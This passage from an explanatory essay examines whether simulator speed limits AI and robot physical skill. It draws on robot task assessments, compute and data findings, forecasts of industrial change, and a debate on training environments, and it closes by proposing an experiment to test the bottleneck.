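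These results refute the broad conclusion that the speed of physical simulation limits machine intelligence, but they leave open whether it limits physical skill. It could also limit some desk jobs. Mechanical engineering, for example, may count as a non-physical occupation, but an engineer who designs a bracket has to predict whether it will hold. A system that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would need to make such predictions well, though it could get many of them from slow simulations, textbooks and other people's tests.

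### What robots can do

Progress with robots has been less even. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed 14 tasks by how reliably and quickly autonomous robots could do them, at what cost, and in how many settings.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
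| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking and placing warehouse items, navigating underwater |

Robots have made an omelette, a peanut butter sandwich and pan-fried shrimp. But Rivière and Denain found no general-purpose robot that had made pasta or a salad, and none that had used what it already knew to learn new recipes from a few demonstrations. The robot that made the sandwich took 2.5 times as long as a person, which would be fast enough for most homes.

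They call *transfer*, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining, the "main bottleneck". Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers, but towels vary much less than a family's laundry.

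Rivière and Denain say that simulation transfers to reality more reliably for navigation than for handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. If simulation speed were the main cause of this gap, faster simulators should have closed much of it by now. Rivière and Denain instead attribute it to contact forces and tolerance for error, which agrees with the results from walking robots and robot hands.

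### How forecasts treat physical work

Many forecasts leave robots until later or leave them out. One much-discussed model estimates when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It bases the date on METR's measurements, growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, so it doesn't need a physics simulator. FutureSearch notes that prominent forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in early 2026 because of rapid progress at Anthropic.

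In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI could transform society, expects machines to speed up industry after they speed up AI research. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but factories will need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even after somebody has developed a perfect one. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI takes to train. In this account, production delays physical change even if the robots' software is already perfect, because simulation can't manufacture their parts.

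*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes three phases of this growth. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. The first phase matters for the argument about simulation because it doesn't need skilled robots. An AI could tell a technician through an earpiece which valve to turn, and the technician would supply the dexterity that robots lack. AI could therefore raise physical output while robots still failed at manual tasks such as making a salad.

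Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticises forecasts that mention the shortage of robot data and then assume a superintelligent AI would "solve robotics". It calls for a better understanding of how much AI progress speeds up robotics. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says this link is currently weak. Robotics companies use small models to understand commands and identify objects, and these models are already good enough for that. A better frontier model therefore doesn't usually produce a better robot, though the think tank argues that this could change.

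Simulator speed is not a main input to any of these forecasts. The people who look most closely at robots also name other obstacles first, so the omission may not be an oversight, even though forecasters have paid less attention to robots than to software.

### Computing power, data and hardware

Epoch AI, the research group that published Rivière and Denain's assessment, concludes that computing power, which is closely related to simulation speed, doesn't seem to be what holds robots back. Using data up to mid-2025, it found that the largest robot models for handling objects typically took about 1% as much computing to train as the largest AI models in other fields. π0.5, one of the best-known, used roughly one 3,400th as much as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out two months earlier.

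This also counts against the claim that simulators are too slow, at least for learning. A team can double its aggregate simulation speed by renting twice as many graphics cards. If robots only needed more simulated practice, companies with hundreds of millions of dollars could have bought it, just as AI companies bought computing power for language models. But money can't raise single-world speed as easily, and extra cards don't make a simulated egg more realistic. Epoch AI's figures also cover model training and may leave out computing spent on simulation.

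Real-world data is the most common candidate. According to Inference Magazine, robots lack a large and varied enough set of examples to learn general behaviour, whereas language models began with an enormous supply of text. Rivière and Denain illustrate the value of variety with π0.5, which Physical Intelligence trained on data from about 104 homes. The robot could then tidy homes it had never seen nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes, but it still often failed on the first try.

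*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) combines results from 327 papers and finds that robots perform better with more data, larger models and more computing power. It does not examine simulator speed, but a faster simulator can produce more data. How much this helps depends on whether simulated data is as useful as real data, which Levine and the companies that sell simulation disagree about.

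Companies still rely on different sources of training data. Rivière and Denain report that Skild AI trains its models on huge numbers of simulations with many kinds of robot body, 1X starts from video generators, and Generalist AI uses a large collection of real robot data. Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, lists large-scale simulation as one of eight ways to improve robots, alongside internet video, recordings from a human point of view, remote steering and others. He thinks that by the end of 2026 robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% reliability across general tasks. That looks very optimistic given Rivière and Denain's finding that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time in a set of difficult household challenges, even after training on each task. But if Rintamaki is right that developers can pursue all eight routes at once, a shortage on any one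 matters less.

Hardware also limits robots. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and Figure's humanoid costs $130,000. Rivière and Denain think many consumers would buy a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability if it cost around $20,000. Better simulation might help engineers design a cheaper robot, but companies would still have to manufacture it.

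### Training environments

In 2020, soon after OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3, a researcher argued on an AI safety forum that forecasters paid too little attention to *training environments*, the tasks and surroundings in which a system learns. Programs had learned to play chess and Go brilliantly but could do little else, although researchers had once expected that playing such games well would require general intelligence. Training rewards a system for performing its training task, so a general ability will develop only if the environment makes that ability useful and lets the system reach it by small improvements.

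Human evolution doesn't prove that such environments are common. Any beings intelligent enough to wonder where their intelligence came from will find that their ancestors had a suitable environment, however rare such environments are. The researcher listed many features that may have helped, including large social groups, teaching, dexterous fingers and the need to coordinate a hunt. Some of these would be hard to recreate, and even the best video games were far from allowing flexible tool use.

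The researcher thinks the scarce thing is knowing what to simulate, which is a different claim from the one about simulation speed. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and far faster than people play it, yet practice at Go has not produced a general intelligence. Even with 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future, the field might not know what to train them on.

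Critics replied that a lack of environments wasn't holding anyone back at the time. Programs had struggled for years with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, even though researchers could train them on the game itself, and GPT-3 had been trained on less than one full pass through its collection of text. The researcher accepted that the argument was weaker for 2020 than for later decades. Another participant had come to think that good environments might not be so hard to design, because GPT-3 had learned such varied things from predicting text. Progress since then in software, mathematics and forecasting supports that view for desk work. It is much weaker evidence about robots, for which nobody has found an equally rich source of practice.

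### Whether intelligence needs a rich physical world

People also disagree about how much physics such an environment would need. Some argue that the real world's complexity was crucial to the evolution of intelligence, and that simulating a comparably complex world will be very difficult. If so, a slow or crude simulator could delay the development of even an AI that never has to move anything.

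The other side argues that most of the complexity came from other organisms. An animal that competes, cooperates and communicates with others faces problems that grow harder as the others become cleverer. A program that simulates many learning agents gets this complexity without modelling any more physics, much as self-play made the traffic harder for simulated cars. On this view, any complicated rule for how materials break would do about as well as real chemistry until the agents began to build technology that depended on the details, and by then they would already be intelligent.

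One supporter of this view estimated that a small team with $10 million to $100 million could build a simulated world as complex as the one in which humans evolved, and might even design special chips to run it fast enough. The estimate draws on the computer game Minecraft, which took at most about 25 developers ten years, and whose core one person wrote in his spare time in two. The figures are a guess, and they cover the world but not the agents, whose learning would probably need far more computing.

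A sceptic objected that Minecraft contains no human language. Language models benefit from concepts that people developed over thousands of years and wrote down, while agents in a simulated world would have to invent them or learn them from someone. Inventing them by trial and error could take vastly more computing. A defender of simulated worlds replied that an agent could be raised like a child, with perhaps a thousand volunteers each spending a couple of weeks talking to it. At 40 hours a week, that would give it 80,000 hours of conversation, more than the roughly 58,000 hours a child is awake in ten years.

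Whether intelligence could have evolved without a rich physical world remains an open question, because nobody has produced a general intelligence with or without simulating one. The question now matters less for forecasts. Developers of language models began with text, which contains much of what people have learned from the real world, instead of a simulated world. Their success shows that AI can make substantial progress without such a simulation, though it doesn't settle the evolutionary question.

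### A test for the bottleneck

If simulation speed is the bottleneck for physical skill, making simulators ten times faster at the same accuracy should shorten the time to a new real-world skill by more than a tenfold improvement in any other input. When the work consists of separate stages, the saving is easy to calculate:

time saved by a tenfold speedup = 0.9 × time now spent on that stage

The omelette team spends two of its 42 days on simulated practice, so a simulator ten times faster would save 1.8 days. If the team spends 25 of the other 40 days using a real kitchen to find and correct the simulator's mistakes, cutting that work to a tenth would save 22.5 days. But before the team had a simulator, practice took 60 of 100 days, and speeding it up tenfold would have saved 54. Simulation speed can therefore be the bottleneck at first and stop being one once engineers improve it.

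No published experiment has compared the inputs in this way and measured the time until a real robot had the skill, but two results cover parts of the comparison. A simulated humanoid gained more from SuperMimic's learning method than from seven extra graphics cards, and simulated cars drove much better after practising on more maps. Both results suggest that better algorithms and more varied practice can help more than speed, but they measure success only in simulation.

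The closest evidence from real robots comes from Zakka and colleagues, who spent nearly eight weeks working on six robots. Even a hundred of their longest training runs, at about half an hour each, would take about two days back to back, so a simulator ten times faster would have saved less than two days. The evidence points the other way for soft tissue and fluids. In the surgical simulator of Ou and colleagues, simulation took up most of the training time on most tasks involving these materials. Whether a faster simulator would also shorten the time to a useful surgical robot depends on how much work remains after training.

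A proper test could give several robotics teams the same robot and the same new task, such as making an omelette. One team would get a simulator ten times as fast, and each of the others would get ten times as many simulated kitchens, hours of real recordings, robots or graphics cards for learning. The researchers would count the days until each team's robot succeeded in 90% of attempts in kitchens it had never seen. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 attempts per robot, or 33 hours of cooking at ten minutes an omelette.

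The result would still not account for cost. Ten times as many robots might cost millions of dollars, while a faster simulator might be a free download, so a team could sensibly choose the simulator even if the extra robots would save more time. The result would probably also differ between omelettes and wooden blocks, because an egg takes far more computing to simulate than a block, and its properties are harder to measure.
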